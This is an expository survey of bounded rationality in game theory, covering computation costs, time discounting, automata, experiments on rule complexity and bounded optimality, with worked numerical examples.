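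Players can also use less computation. Halpern and colleagues mention "quick-and-dirty" methods, in which the player passes if they don't find an answer soon. For example, 54% of odd numbers are divisible by 3, 5 or 7. A player who answers "composite" for those and passes on the rest earns about $1.54 on average, minus a small charge for three divisions. Long numbers are also rarely prime, so a player could answer "composite" without looking at the number. At 1,000 bits, about one in 350 odd numbers is prime, which is too many to risk losing $1,000. But above about 2,900 bits, this strategy earns more on average than passing.

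The player has to choose the machine before seeing the number. For any particular number, either a machine that always prints "prime" or one that always prints "composite" gives the right answer with almost no computation, but the player doesn't know which.

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) extends the model to players who are unsure how long a machine will run or whether its answer is correct. Such a player can assign some probability to 91 being prime, although it equals 7 × 13. In the paper's version of the game, a right answer earns 10 and passing earns 1. There is no penalty for the first 2^20 steps of computation, about a million, but a machine that runs longer incurs a penalty of 10. A player who is sure that a machine is correct, but gives it a two-thirds chance of finishing in time, expects to earn about 6.67 by running it and should do so.

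### When randomising costs extra

Nash's theorem assumes that randomising does not reduce a player's payoff. Halpern and Pass use rock-paper-scissors to show how the theorem can fail without this assumption. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, but 1 is deducted from a player's payoff for using a machine with a fixed move, and 2 for using a machine that randomises.

This game has no equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move earns at least as much on average as any random choice and incurs a smaller charge, so neither player would randomise in equilibrium. But if both moves are fixed, a player who isn't winning would switch to the move that beats the opponent's. The time-limited game of matching pennies with a bonus for printing has no equilibrium for the same reason, so an equilibrium can fail to exist under caps as well as charges.

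The problem remains even if the first 10,000 steps are free and only later steps are charged for. In equilibrium, each player would have to play each move with probability exactly 1/3. A machine that tosses at most 10,000 coins can't do this, because it has 2^10,000 equally likely results and that number isn't divisible by 3. It can come extremely close by tossing two coins, assigning three of the four possible results to the three moves, and trying again if the fourth comes up. If all 5,000 attempts fail, which happens with a probability of about 1 in 10^3010, it plays rock. There is therefore an approximate equilibrium with a negligible error.

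Halpern and Pass prove that an exact equilibrium exists if three conditions hold:

- The players choose from a finite set of machines that don't randomise, and there are finitely many possible inputs.
- Choosing among these machines at random adds nothing to their cost.
- The probabilities and payoffs in the game are computable.

The proof is difficult partly because equilibrium probabilities can be irrational. Halpern and Pass show that at least one equilibrium has computable probabilities, which a machine can produce exactly. To take an action with probability 1/3, for example, the machine draws the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 until they determine whether the number is below 1/3. This takes two digits on average but has no upper limit, so no fixed allowance of free steps is enough.

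Letting players randomise at no charge is easier to defend if the probabilities describe what other players believe. On this view, which Halpern and Pass take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, each player uses a fixed machine, and only the opponents are uncertain which one it is.

A charge for randomising may also explain some real behaviour. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that professional tennis players switch too often between serving left and serving right. Halpern and Pass point out that such a pattern can be stable if exploiting it takes the receiver too much effort. Suppose a right guess is worth 1 point and a wrong guess −1. A receiver who guesses right 50.1% of the time gains only 2 points over 1,000 serves, and may do better to concentrate on returning the ball.

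### Cooperation when memory has a price

A small charge for memory can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma even when the players know which round is last. In Halpern and Pass's version, a machine receives the opponent's previous move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory of its own. A fixed charge applies to any machine that uses memory.

A player has to count rounds to defect against tit-for-tat only in the last one. In a 100-round game with a discount factor of 0.9, the defection adds 2 × 0.9^99 points, or about 0.00006, to a total of nearly 30. Any larger charge for the memory needed to count makes the defection unprofitable. Without discounting, the charge would have to be at least 2 points to cancel the gain.

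A player without memory can't single out the last round. If it sometimes defects after the opponent has cooperated, it will probably do so early in the game and provoke retaliation. In Halpern and Pass's version of the game, each player gets −3 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets −5. With these payoffs, such a defection loses the player more than it gains if the discount factor is above 1/2 and the game has more than two rounds. Two tit-for-tat players are then in equilibrium and cooperate throughout. Halpern and Pass consider this a more satisfying explanation of human cooperation than Neyman's equilibria, which rely on complicated strategies and large automata.

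The result holds only if the charge for tit-for-tat is no higher than the charge for "always cooperate". If the charge for reacting to the opponent's last move were even slightly higher than for ignoring it, the equilibrium would fail, as it does in Rubinstein's model.

In Hernández and Solan's infinitely repeated game, a player's utility is its average payoff minus a charge of c for each state. They prove a folk theorem for two players as c approaches zero, provided each player gets more than the other can hold it to with a fixed move. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. The players can, for example, alternate between mutual cooperation and a round in which only player 1 defects, for average payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5, which Abreu and Rubinstein's theory excludes.

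The construction has to stop players from dropping the states they need for punishment. For a chosen number k, play has three phases:

1. Both players defect for k³ rounds.
2. They alternate between k rounds of mutual cooperation and k rounds of mutual defection, for a little over 2k² rounds in all.
3. They repeat a cycle with the desired average payoffs forever.

For k = 10, one player needs 1,201 states and the other 1,211. Neither can drop the punishment states, because the first phase uses them. A player who detects a deviation returns to the start, which begins another long period of defection.

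In the third phase, the players reuse states from the second instead of adding new ones. A reused state has to accept more than one move by the opponent, so an opponent who knew which states were reused could deviate there without being punished. Each player therefore picks them at random before the game. Finding them would require a much larger automaton, and the penalty for the extra states would exceed the gain from deviating. Under Rubinstein's infinitesimal penalty, by contrast, a player would add any number of states for the smallest gain. Hernández and Solan compare the three phases to two strangers who exchange threats, then make small talk and finally do business.

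This model doesn't charge players for choosing an automaton at random. Hernández and Solan defend this by distinguishing an employer, who can plan without limits, from an employee, who has to carry out the plan. They don't extend the theorem to more than two players, because each opponent might require a different punishment and it isn't clear how to fit all the punishments into the opening.

### Discounting payoffs by computing time

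In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam shrink a player's payoff as time passes instead of subtracting a charge from it. A player who computes for t steps keeps a fraction (1 − r)^t of the payoff, where r is the player's *discount rate*. With a rate of 10^(−6), a thousand steps reduce the payoff by 0.1% and a million steps reduce it by 63%. The rate depends on the player's patience and the speed of its computer. If two players would each lose half their payoff in one second, but one computer performs a million steps per second and the other a trillion, their rates are roughly 10^(−6) and 10^(−12).

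Fortnow and Santhanam object that fixed deadlines penalize small delays too heavily. If Bob has 100 seconds to solve a problem and his program needs 101, he loses everything, although in real life the extra second would hardly matter. A more general rule might allow Bob t² steps whenever Alice has t, but they see no clear reason why players should face such a rule, whereas discounting is already well established in economics. Their objection to fixed deadlines is weaker when the deadline is real, as in a chess game played with a clock.

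The main example is the *factoring game*, in which Alice names a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. If he succeeds, he gets 2 and Alice gets 1. If he fails, she gets 2 and he gets 1. Bob always wins if computation is free, but in practice one would expect Alice to win, because most specialists believe factoring is hard.

Alice needs a number that she can write down in few steps but that takes Bob many steps to factor. If her rate is 10^(−6), she can write a random number of about 50,000 binary digits and lose only about 5% of her payoff. If Bob's rate is 10^(−12), he can take roughly 10^12 steps before he loses most of his payoff. If he is very unlikely to factor the number in that time, he does best to give up at once and take a payoff of 1.

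To make this precise, Fortnow and Santhanam let both discount rates approach zero, as if computers kept getting faster. In a *uniform equilibrium*, each player uses a fixed program that can read the current rates, and no other fixed program earns more in the limit. They also assume that Bob's rate is Alice's rate raised to some power c, such as c = 2 in the example above. They then prove two theorems:

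- Suppose that, however Alice quickly generates her numbers, some randomised polynomial-time method factors nearly all of them. Then Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium, provided c is large enough.
- Suppose Alice can quickly generate numbers so hard that no such method factors more than a vanishing share of them. Then there is a uniform equilibrium in which she wins.

In their abstract, Fortnow and Santhanam describe this as an exact equivalence between Alice's ability to win and the average-case hardness of factoring. However, the theorems don't settle what happens if a fast method can factor half of Alice's numbers but none can factor nearly all of them. In the body of the paper, they call the second theorem "essentially" a converse of the first.

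The assumption about discount rates determines how fast Bob must be able to factor to win. If the fastest method took about n³ steps for a typical n-bit number, Bob would win with c = 4, but Alice could win with c = 2. If their rates were equal, Alice could win unless Bob could factor a number in little more time than it takes to read it.

Even when factoring is hard, there is another uniform equilibrium in which Alice names the number 2 and Bob wins. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice, who moves first, would choose the equilibrium she prefers.

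The model charges for time but not for program size. If Bob could use a different program for each discount rate, he could include a table of every number that Alice might find worth writing, along with its factors. Looking up her number would take little longer than reading it, so he would always win. For 50,000-bit numbers, the table would need about 2^50,000 entries. Requiring the same program for every discount rate rules this out. Fortnow and Santhanam also suggest limiting the program's size directly, which would combine a charge for time with a cap on size.

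Discounting can create an equilibrium where none existed. In the *largest-integer game*, two players each name a whole number. Whoever names the larger number gets 100, and players who name the same number get 50 each. Without discounting, this game doesn't have even an approximate equilibrium. With discounting, writing ever longer numbers eventually reduces the prize to almost nothing. Fortnow and Santhanam prove that a uniform equilibrium then exists, and that both players' payoffs in it approach zero because they spend so long trying to outdo each other.

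A much faster computer can change this result. With a rate of 10^(−12), Bob can write a billion digits for about 0.1% of the prize. Alice, with a rate of 10^(−6), would lose almost the whole prize if she tried to match him.

More generally, every game with bounded and computable payoffs has a uniform equilibrium, even if the players have infinitely many possible moves. Fortnow and Santhanam first ignore anything a program does after a very large number of steps, when almost none of the payoff is left, which reduces the problem to a finite game. A polynomial time limit gives no such cut-off, so in the puzzle game from *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, a player can always do better by computing for longer.

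The payoffs have to be bounded. If a player who named the number i received 2^i, each extra digit would add far more to the payoff than the time spent writing it would subtract.

### Decisions by a single player

Charging for computation can also explain some apparent mistakes that people make when they decide alone. For example, psychologists have found that people give too much weight to first impressions. Halpern, Pass and Seeman show that this can be a sensible response to the effort of taking in evidence.

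Suppose a player has to guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 and earns 1 point for a correct guess. Before guessing, it can read a number of independent signals, each of which is right 70% of the time, and then go with the majority. If reading a signal costs 0.02 points, the results are:

| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Total cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.02 | 0.680 |
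| 3 | 78.4% | 0.06 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.10 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.14 | 0.734 |

A player who decides in advance how many signals to read should choose five and ignore the rest, even if the next hundred would all point the other way.

A cap on memory can produce a similar bias. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2002 model by the economist Andrea Wilson, in which a player with N states receives signals about a fixed fact and must make a decision at an unpredictable time. The best automaton's states form a line from strong belief in one possibility to strong belief in the other. The player very rarely leaves either end after reaching it, so early evidence can outweigh later evidence.

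The two explanations make different predictions about the effect of higher stakes. If a correct guess earns 10 points instead of 1, the player who loses 0.02 points per signal should read 23 signals instead of 5, while the best automaton in Wilson's model stays the same.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman also studied capped players in a changing world. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Times change with probability 0.001 per round, and the player gets a signal about them only after taking the risky action. A player who always knew whether times were good or bad would average 0.5. A simple automaton with five states averages more than 0.4, and one with two states more than 0.15. Adding states beyond five can therefore gain less than 0.1, so even a small charge per state would favour a small automaton.

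In their 2011 paper, Halpern and Pass also put a value on information that only saves computation. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth 10 points and has a combination of 40 binary digits. The player has time to try 2^20 combinations, which gives it about a one in a million chance of opening the safe. If someone reveals the first 20 digits, only 2^20 combinations remain and the player is certain to succeed. The digits are therefore worth almost 10 points. A standard calculation gives them no value, because they contain no information about the secret. This example works equally well with a cap, since it requires only a limit on the number of attempts.

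### Who sets the prices?

A theorist who can choose any complexity function can explain almost any behaviour. Halpern and Pass concede that they could make any computable strategy a player's best choice, whatever the opponents did, by attaching a large enough complexity penalty to every alternative. Their explanation of tit-for-tat is therefore only as good as the evidence that remembering the round number carries a penalty.

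One reply is that people keep using strategies they know aren't the best, because switching takes effort. A proposed experiment on memory would show players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma how many rounds remain. If this changed how they played, it would suggest that keeping count takes effort. Competitive swimmers already use counters that show how many laps are left.

Theorists who cap computation also have to choose the limit, but this is usually one number for each player, and results such as Neyman's hold for a wide range of limits. A complexity function can assign a separate penalty to every machine on every input, so theorists have far more freedom to fit the behaviour after the fact.

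Machine games also charge players for running a machine, but not for finding the best one or working out the charge for each. This makes some hard problems look easy. For example, an opponent might cooperate only if the player's opening moves make a logical formula true. Finding such moves may take exponential time, but a machine with them built in can play them at one step per move. In the model, a player who knows the opponent's program can choose this machine without being charged for the search. Caps on running time or automaton size don't limit this search either.

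Halpern and Pass consider it reasonable not to charge for the choice of machine when players have enough experience to know how the machines behave. In an unfamiliar game, a player would have to compute the probabilities and payoffs needed to compare machines. If the model also charged for that computation, it would be unclear which decision is best for a player who hasn't yet done it.

They sketch a possible solution in which a player starts with a few machines that it understands. One of its options is to think, which costs something but may produce new machines or better estimates of how the existing ones perform. After each round of thinking, the player decides whether to continue or to act with the best machine it has found so far.

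## What do people find costly when they follow a rule?

A theorist who assumes that computation is costly for players has to decide how costly each resource is. In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) measured such costs by having 275 people, mostly undergraduates, follow rules and then state what they would give up to avoid doing so again.

Participants followed rules for which of two letters to type as a random series of two other letters appeared on the screen. One rule was to type x until the letter b appeared, then y until the letter a appeared, and then start again, which is tit-for-tat in different letters. Each task lasted 20 rounds and paid only if the participant typed every letter correctly.

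After trying 14 rules once each, participants named the lowest payment for which they would carry out each rule another ten times. The alternative was to type the same letter throughout for $2. They knew that the computer would draw a payment between $2 and $6 at random, and would assign the rule only if this payment was at least as high as their minimum. They therefore had no reason to exaggerate. Someone who asked for $2.90 valued the trouble of following the rule at 90 cents. These are the average results for six of the rules:

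| Rule | States | States in which the next letter matters | Cost | Time per task | Tasks with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type x until the first a, then y forever (grim trigger) | 2 | 1 | $0.69 | 15 s | 1% |
| Type x until a b, then y until an a, and repeat (tit-for-tat) | 2 | 2 | $1.00 | 57 s | 8% |
| Start with x and switch letters after every a | 2 | 2 | $1.00 | 60 s | 17% |
| Type x until the third b, then y until an a, and repeat | 4 | 4 | $1.23 | 49 s | 7% |
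| Type x until an a, y until a b, x until a b, y until an a, and repeat | 4 | 4 | $1.73 | 74 s | 16% |
| Tit-for-tat, described in four steps | 2 | 2 | $1.79 | 73 s | 9% |

Oprea estimates from all 14 rules that an extra state costs about 24 cents. Having to watch for a letter in one more state costs about 12 cents, which supports Banks and Sundaram's idea that monitoring matters as well as the number of states. Rules that end in a permanent state, like grim trigger, cost about 20 cents less, and an extra state in such a rule adds only about 10 cents.

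People differed widely in how much money they would give up to avoid a rule, and just under 10% wouldn't give up any. The number of states explains only about a quarter of the variation that other features of the rules leave unexplained. Fear of mistakes accounts for little of people's willingness to give up money, since participants who had made at most one mistake in the 14 tasks would still give up about 18 cents per state.

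Tit-for-tat and "switch after every a" have the same number of states, and participants found them equally costly to follow but made mistakes about twice as often with the switching rule. In tit-for-tat, the latest letter alone determines what to type next, so a player who overlooks a letter is soon back in the right state. A player who overlooks an a in the switching rule stays in the wrong state until another mistake cancels the first.

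The costs are also a problem for Halpern and Pass's explanation of cooperation, which requires tit-for-tat to cost no more than "always cooperate". Participants wanted an average of $1 more to play tit-for-tat than to type the same letter throughout, which is the equivalent of "always cooperate".

### Counting, wording and practice

An automaton needs as many states to wait for the third b as to follow the most complicated rule in the table, but waiting for the third b cost participants 50 cents less. After controlling for other features, Oprea estimates the saving at 49 cents, equivalent to about two states. This is roughly what we would expect if people kept a running count, as a program does, instead of treating each number as a separate state.

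People were much worse at simplifying inefficiently described rules. The smallest automaton for tit-for-tat has two states however the rule is described, but the same participants put the cost of following the rule at $1.00 when the description had 18 words and at $1.79 when it had 39.

Part of the apparent cost of states may be a cost of long instructions. Oprea's *Online Appendix for “What Makes a Rule Complex?”* adds the number of words to the analysis. Each word then costs an estimated 1.5 cents, with a standard error of 1 cent, and the estimated cost of a state falls from 24 cents to 17. The standard error for a state rises from 2 cents to 5 because rules with more states generally take more words to describe.

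Three of the rules illustrate the problem. In each, the next letter matters in exactly two states, and only the total number of states differs:

| States | Working memory | Words in the description | Cost | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 18 | $1.00 | 60 s |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 24 | $1.29 | 67 s |
| 4 | 2 bits | 27 | $1.47 | 74 s |

The third state adds 29 cents to the cost and the fourth adds only 18, so the cost isn't a fixed amount per state. At 47 cents per bit of memory, the increases would be about 27 and 20 cents, and at 5.2 cents per word of description, they would be about 31 and 16. Three small rules aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing larger rules could help, such as a count to 15 and a random cycle of 16 moves, which need the same number of states but have descriptions of very different lengths.

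Oprea also varied what participants could see. About 40% saw only the latest letter and their own latest choice, and another 40% saw the whole history. Hiding the history made almost no difference to the average cost. Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, take this as evidence that people mind processing information more than remembering events. But a player who keeps track of the current state doesn't need the history, so hiding it may not give them much more to remember. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that hiding the history added up to about 24 cents, the cost of a state.

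The remaining 20% saw all 20 letters at once and had to work out in their heads what the last choice should be. They put the cost of a rule about 30 cents higher on average, although the rules were the same.

Practice reduced the cost. Some participants carried out one of the two costliest rules ten times, and by the end they took only 66% of their initial time. Those who had made almost no mistakes at the start then lowered their stated cost by 48 cents, about the cost of two states. When Oprea replaced the letters in the rule with different ones, the reduction was only 25 cents, and almost all of the gain in speed disappeared. Practice does not change a strategy's automaton, running time or memory use, so none of these measures can capture this effect.

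### Choosing a simpler rule

Banovetz and Oprea let people choose their own rules in a game with two options. Whichever option a player chose first gave 65 points every time. The other option also gave a fixed number of points, equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100, but the player could find out which only by trying it. After each round the game had a 10% chance of ending. The best plan is to try the other option in the second round and to go back only if it gives 0 points.

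An automaton that picks its first option at random needs four states to do this, because it has to record which option it started with and whether the other turned out to be worthless. If it always starts with the same option, three states are enough. Simpler rules lose points. Two of them, always choosing the same option and choosing at random in every round, take one state each.

Sixty people played 20 of these games without help. The letters that selected the options changed every round, so players couldn't keep track by resting a finger on a key. Another 60 people played with the payoffs they had discovered displayed next to the options. Banovetz and Oprea report that 35% of the unaided players followed the best plan, compared with 72% of those with the display. Another 42% of the unaided players often made plainly bad choices, such as leaving an option that had just yielded 100, and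 most of them seemed to choose at random. Among players with the display, 3% often made such choices. The unaided players lost about a quarter of the points they could have earned, whereas the players in Rubinstein's model never give up payoff to save a state.

Banovetz and Oprea also gave a third group a distracting second task. This group took twice as long to decide, but its rules did not differ systematically from those of the other unaided players. The display therefore seems to have helped by removing the need to track states, and not just by making the game easier.

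However, the display doesn't separate the effects of memory and description length, because a player who can see the payoffs can follow the rule "try the unknown option, then take the higher number", which is short and requires no memory. A better clue is that, among players who understood the instructions well and followed the best plan, 75% of those without the display always started with the same option, compared with only 21% of those with it. "Always start with option 1" adds an instruction to the program so that the player has one less fact to remember. People who adopt this habit are saving working memory rather than shortening the program.

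### Complexity and cooperation

Jones (2014), in *Strategic complexity and cooperation*, made cooperative strategies more complex in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. In some versions, the move that counted as cooperation depended on the state of the game, so a cooperative player had to track it. Participants became less likely to cooperate and more likely to use a simple selfish strategy. Cooperation also fell when the defecting move depended on the state, which complicates the punishments that sustain cooperation. People with higher standardised test scores were more likely to cooperate.

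Banovetz and Oprea regard this as indirect evidence, because Jones changed the game itself as well as the effort of playing it. People can cope with some added complexity. In *Dynamic Incentives and Markov Perfection* (2015), participants in another two-state version of the prisoner's dilemma readily based their moves on both the current state and the recent history.

Studies of the ordinary repeated game fit the idea that people avoid complexity unless it is worthwhile. Oprea cites a 2018 review by Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette in which "always defect", grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for more than 70% of the strategies in most studies. But when a computer sometimes changed the players' moves at random, a majority used strategies that are more complex than tit-for-tat and avoid long cycles of retaliation after an accident. An aversion to complexity could explain both findings,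 while a fixed limit tight enough to explain the simple strategies would rule out the complex ones. Neither finding measures how strong the aversion is, since players may also choose simple strategies because they expect their opponents to do so.

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants that they were playing against a computer that used grim trigger, which removed uncertainty about the opponent. The best response was either to cooperate throughout or to defect throughout, depending on the payoffs and the chance that the game continued. Yet only 1–3% of participants always played as rational choice theory predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. The difficulty of carrying out a strategy can hardly explain this, because both strategies are about as simple as a strategy can be. Some participants may have had trouble working out which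 one was right.

### The effort of working out a move

Devetag and Warglien (2003), in *Games and phone numbers*, tested whether short-term memory affects reasoning about games. They measured how many digits each of 67 students could repeat after hearing them once. The students then answered three puzzles about games against a perfectly rational opponent.

In one puzzle, the student could stop at once and receive 20, or pass. If the student passed, the opponent could stop, leaving the student with 10, or pass and let the student take 30. Since the opponent would get 20 by stopping but only 10 by passing, the student should stop immediately.

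Students who could repeat more digits tended to solve more puzzles. The rank correlation was a modest 0.29, and for two of the three puzzles taken separately it was about 0.16 and not statistically significant. Devetag and Warglien point out that the students had unlimited time and could look at the puzzles throughout, which probably weakened the effect of memory. The students made only one decision in each game, so the experiment concerns the memory needed to find a good move rather than to carry out a repeated strategy.

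The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a rule is to discover. Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, showed people the inputs and outputs of small automata and tested whether they could work out the rules. People succeeded 76%, 64% and 35% of the time on three automata that each had two states.

We learn much less about running time from these experiments. All of Oprea's rules take about one computing step per round, so they don't differ in running time as computer scientists measure it. People do take longer on some rules than others, and those rules generally cost more, because largely the same features raise both time and cost. But the time itself seems to explain little of the cost. After allowing for states and other features, an extra minute spent on a rule adds only about 6 cents to its cost, while an extra state still adds 23 cents. People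 who took longer on average didn't report noticeably higher costs either. However, Oprea deliberately gave participants little reason to save time. In the later sessions, those who finished early had to wait for everyone else, so a faster rule didn't let them leave sooner.

A 2011 experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin comes closer to varying the amount of computation. Participants chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 options and had to add several numbers to work out each option's value. Many settled for an option that seemed good enough instead of finding the best one, and the number of figures to add affected how often they did so. Oprea suggests that the cost of calculating each value adds to the cost of keeping track of the search.

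Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts, among others, have studied how computational complexity affects people's performance on optimisation problems. Oprea proposes combining that approach with his own by measuring what people would pay to avoid carrying out the methods for solving such problems. Experimenters would probably have to describe these methods as Turing machines, because finite automata leave out most of the computation.

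## Should time and memory limits come first in a model of a bounded agent?

Finite automata leave out most of the computation that players do, which is one reason some theorists would rather limit a player's time and memory. Chen and colleagues point out that a finite automaton can't carry out some rules that are trivial to program, such as defecting when the opponent has defected more often than cooperated. An unrestricted Turing machine can, but it may also run for any length of time and use any amount of tape before it moves. They therefore keep the Turing machine and limit its running time or its storage. Earlier work limited the length of the program instead, but a short program can still run for a very long time and use a lot of storage.

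*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* gives another reason to prefer Turing machines: they can play games with infinitely many possible moves. In its factoring game, Alice may name any whole number, and a finite automaton's table can't list every number she might choose.

The complaint about automata is weaker when the game has a last round. Over a million rounds, an automaton with about a million states can follow the majority rule, because it can stop counting once one side leads by half a million, a lead the remaining rounds can't overturn. Counting states then makes a 21-bit counter look harder to keep than it is, but it doesn't exclude the rule.

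An example from Aaronson helps explain why a short description may be of little use to the player who has it. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has about 13 million digits. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" describes an even larger prime, and a short program would eventually print it, yet few people would say that we know this prime. Aaronson suggests that the difference is one of running time. We have a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but none that we can prove is similarly fast for the second. Similarly, a player can have the description "play a best response to this opponent" and still not know what to do in round 1.

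### Bounded optimality

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, take a player's limits from the machine it runs on. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected payoff when program l runs on machine M in environments drawn from a set E. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that M can run has a higher V. In symbols, it is

argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

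Time matters in this definition because the environment can change while the program is running. A chess program that searches the whole game tree would find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian remark that it might take 10^50 times too long, so it would lose a tournament game on time. Memory matters because the program has to fit in the machine. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs. At least one of them gets the best results against a given population of opponents under tournament conditions, so bounded optimality is always achievable, even if nobody knows which program achieves it.

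The definition ranks programs because it is hard to say what a limited player should do in a single decision. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a player should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. A chess player would then examine the lines of play that lead to the best move in the time available. But working out which lines to examine also takes time, possibly more than examining them. A player can use a quick, imperfect method to choose them, but in any one position another choice might have been better. The method is justified only by how well it does over many positions, and the player applies the same program to all of them.

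Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with an agent that has three rules for choosing an action, called A, B and C here. A takes 2 seconds and gives a recommendation worth 0.2 points, B takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. A program runs some of these rules in a fixed order. When the deadline arrives, the agent acts on the best recommendation it has so far, and gets nothing if it has none.

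If the agent knows the deadline, it should run the best single rule that finishes in time, such as C for a deadline of 8 seconds. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. If the agent runs A and then B, it has A's answer after 2 seconds and B's after 7. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between those times and a 30% chance of coming later, so the expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation for other programs, and for a machine four times as fast, gives:

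| Program | Original machine | Machine four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| A, then B | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| B, then C | 0.25 | 0.58 |

No program beats B alone on the original machine, but a sequence of rules can do better than any single rule. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. When letters arrived ten seconds apart on average, the best sequence of recognition programs did about 7% better than the best single program on the same hardware.

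Bounded optimality supports treating time as an important limit, but it doesn't put time ahead of other resources, because the machine an agent runs on limits speed, memory and program length together. Russell and Subramanian describe Neyman's theorem about cooperation between automata as essentially a bounded-optimality result with a limit on space.

### The lookup-table objection

A player with a large enough table hardly has to compute. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) compares this to learning multiplication tables by heart. Someone who memorised the product of every pair of two- and three-digit numbers, about half a million entries, could multiply any such pair without calculating.

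The same is true of any single finite game. Every strategy is a finite table, and a player can follow one branch of it at about one step per round. If the size of the table is not limited, even a strict limit on time per move rules out almost no strategies.

One reply is to count the table's size. Chen and colleagues do this for players with limited memory by counting the bits that specify a player's rule as part of the space it uses. A table with 10^30 entries is then too large for such a player. But this reply doesn't work when the table is small and its contents are hard to find. Against an opponent who cooperates only after seeing a solution to a formula with 100 variables, the player needs to store only 100 bits and an instruction to defect afterwards.

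Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, reply by requiring one strategy to win every game in a family. The strategy is a Turing machine that takes a description of the game and the history so far, and outputs a move. Its running time must stay within a chosen complexity class, such as polynomial time, as the games and histories get larger.

Their main example is a family of games about logical formulas. A refuter secretly picks one part of a formula. A verifier then sets the variables to true or false one at a time, and wins if this makes the chosen part true. Because the verifier doesn't know which part was chosen, it can be sure of winning only with values that make every part true.

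Each winnable game has a simple winning strategy. If the formula has k variables, a machine with k + 2 states can output values that satisfy it. A single general strategy can win every winnable game by searching for such values, but the search takes exponential time. Dima and Jamroga prove that no polynomial-time strategy can win them all unless P = NP. If one existed, anyone could test a formula by playing that strategy against each of the refuter's choices. The strategy would win every time exactly when the formula had a solution, so this test would solve the satisfiability problem in polynomial time.

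Time limits matter here because no finite table covers the whole family. Dima and Jamroga show that if a single player in a single game has a winning strategy, then the player has one that runs in time proportional to the length of the history. The machine that runs it may be enormous, but its size counts as a constant because the game is fixed.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, uses the same approach for a person deciding alone. Suppose an investor earns 10 by investing in a good firm, 2 by investing in a bad one, and 5 by keeping the money. The investor reads a report and knows the process that produced it, including the firm's accounting and auditing procedures. Keeping the money guarantees at least half of the best expected payoff after any report. Liu's theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time rule can guarantee even 51% of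 that payoff after every report from every possible process.

This holds even if each process can produce only two different reports. For any one such process, the investor could look up what to do in a two-line table. The problem is hard only because one rule must work for every process.

Whether it is reasonable to require a single strategy for all games depends on whether the player can prepare for each game separately. Dima and Jamroga give the example of an attacker who develops a new method whenever a security system moves to longer keys. They call this *adaptive* ability, as opposed to the *uniform* ability of an attacker with one method for all key lengths. They think designers should worry about both. In the formula games, the verifier has adaptive ability in polynomial time, but has uniform ability only if P = NP.

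### Particular sizes and particular machines

Results about families of games describe how running time grows with the size of the game, so they don't establish whether a game of one fixed size is easy or hard. A strategy that takes 10^30 × n steps runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice. Likewise, Dima and Jamroga's theorem doesn't show that any particular formula with 100 variables is hard.

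Dima and Jamroga turned to growth rates because fixed limits seemed arbitrary. If a recipe of 10 symbols is simple enough for someone using a coffee machine, it is hard to say why one of 11 symbols is too complex. Aaronson similarly worries that small differences in running time, such as n steps versus 2n, depend heavily on technology and on details of the model. The line between polynomial and exponential time is much more stable. Giving a Turing machine a second tape or encoding its input differently changes the number of steps, but almost never moves a problem across that line. Polynomial-time programs can also use one another as parts and still run in polynomial time.

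Quantum computers are an exception to this stability, since they can solve some problems in polynomial time that nobody knows how to solve that fast on ordinary computers. Aaronson considers it an advantage that the distinction is sensitive to such a large change in the machine. Dima and Jamroga are less sure that polynomial time will remain the right boundary, so they let the theorist choose the complexity class.

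Changing the programming language adds at most a constant to a strategy's description length, but that constant can be larger than the whole description of a short rule such as tit-for-tat. Similarly, constant factors in running time can matter more than growth rates in small problems. Description length is therefore not clearly better defined than running time when the strategies are short and the problems are small.

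A clearer advantage of description length is that it doesn't depend on the speed of the machine. In Russell and Subramanian's example, rule B does better than rule C on the slow machine and worse on the fast one, although the length of each rule stays the same. But speed matters to an agent facing a deadline, and the agent would sometimes choose the wrong rule if it used a measure that ignored speed.

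Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard that depends less on the machine. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is some number k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, the program does at least as well on a machine k times as fast as any other program does on the original machine.

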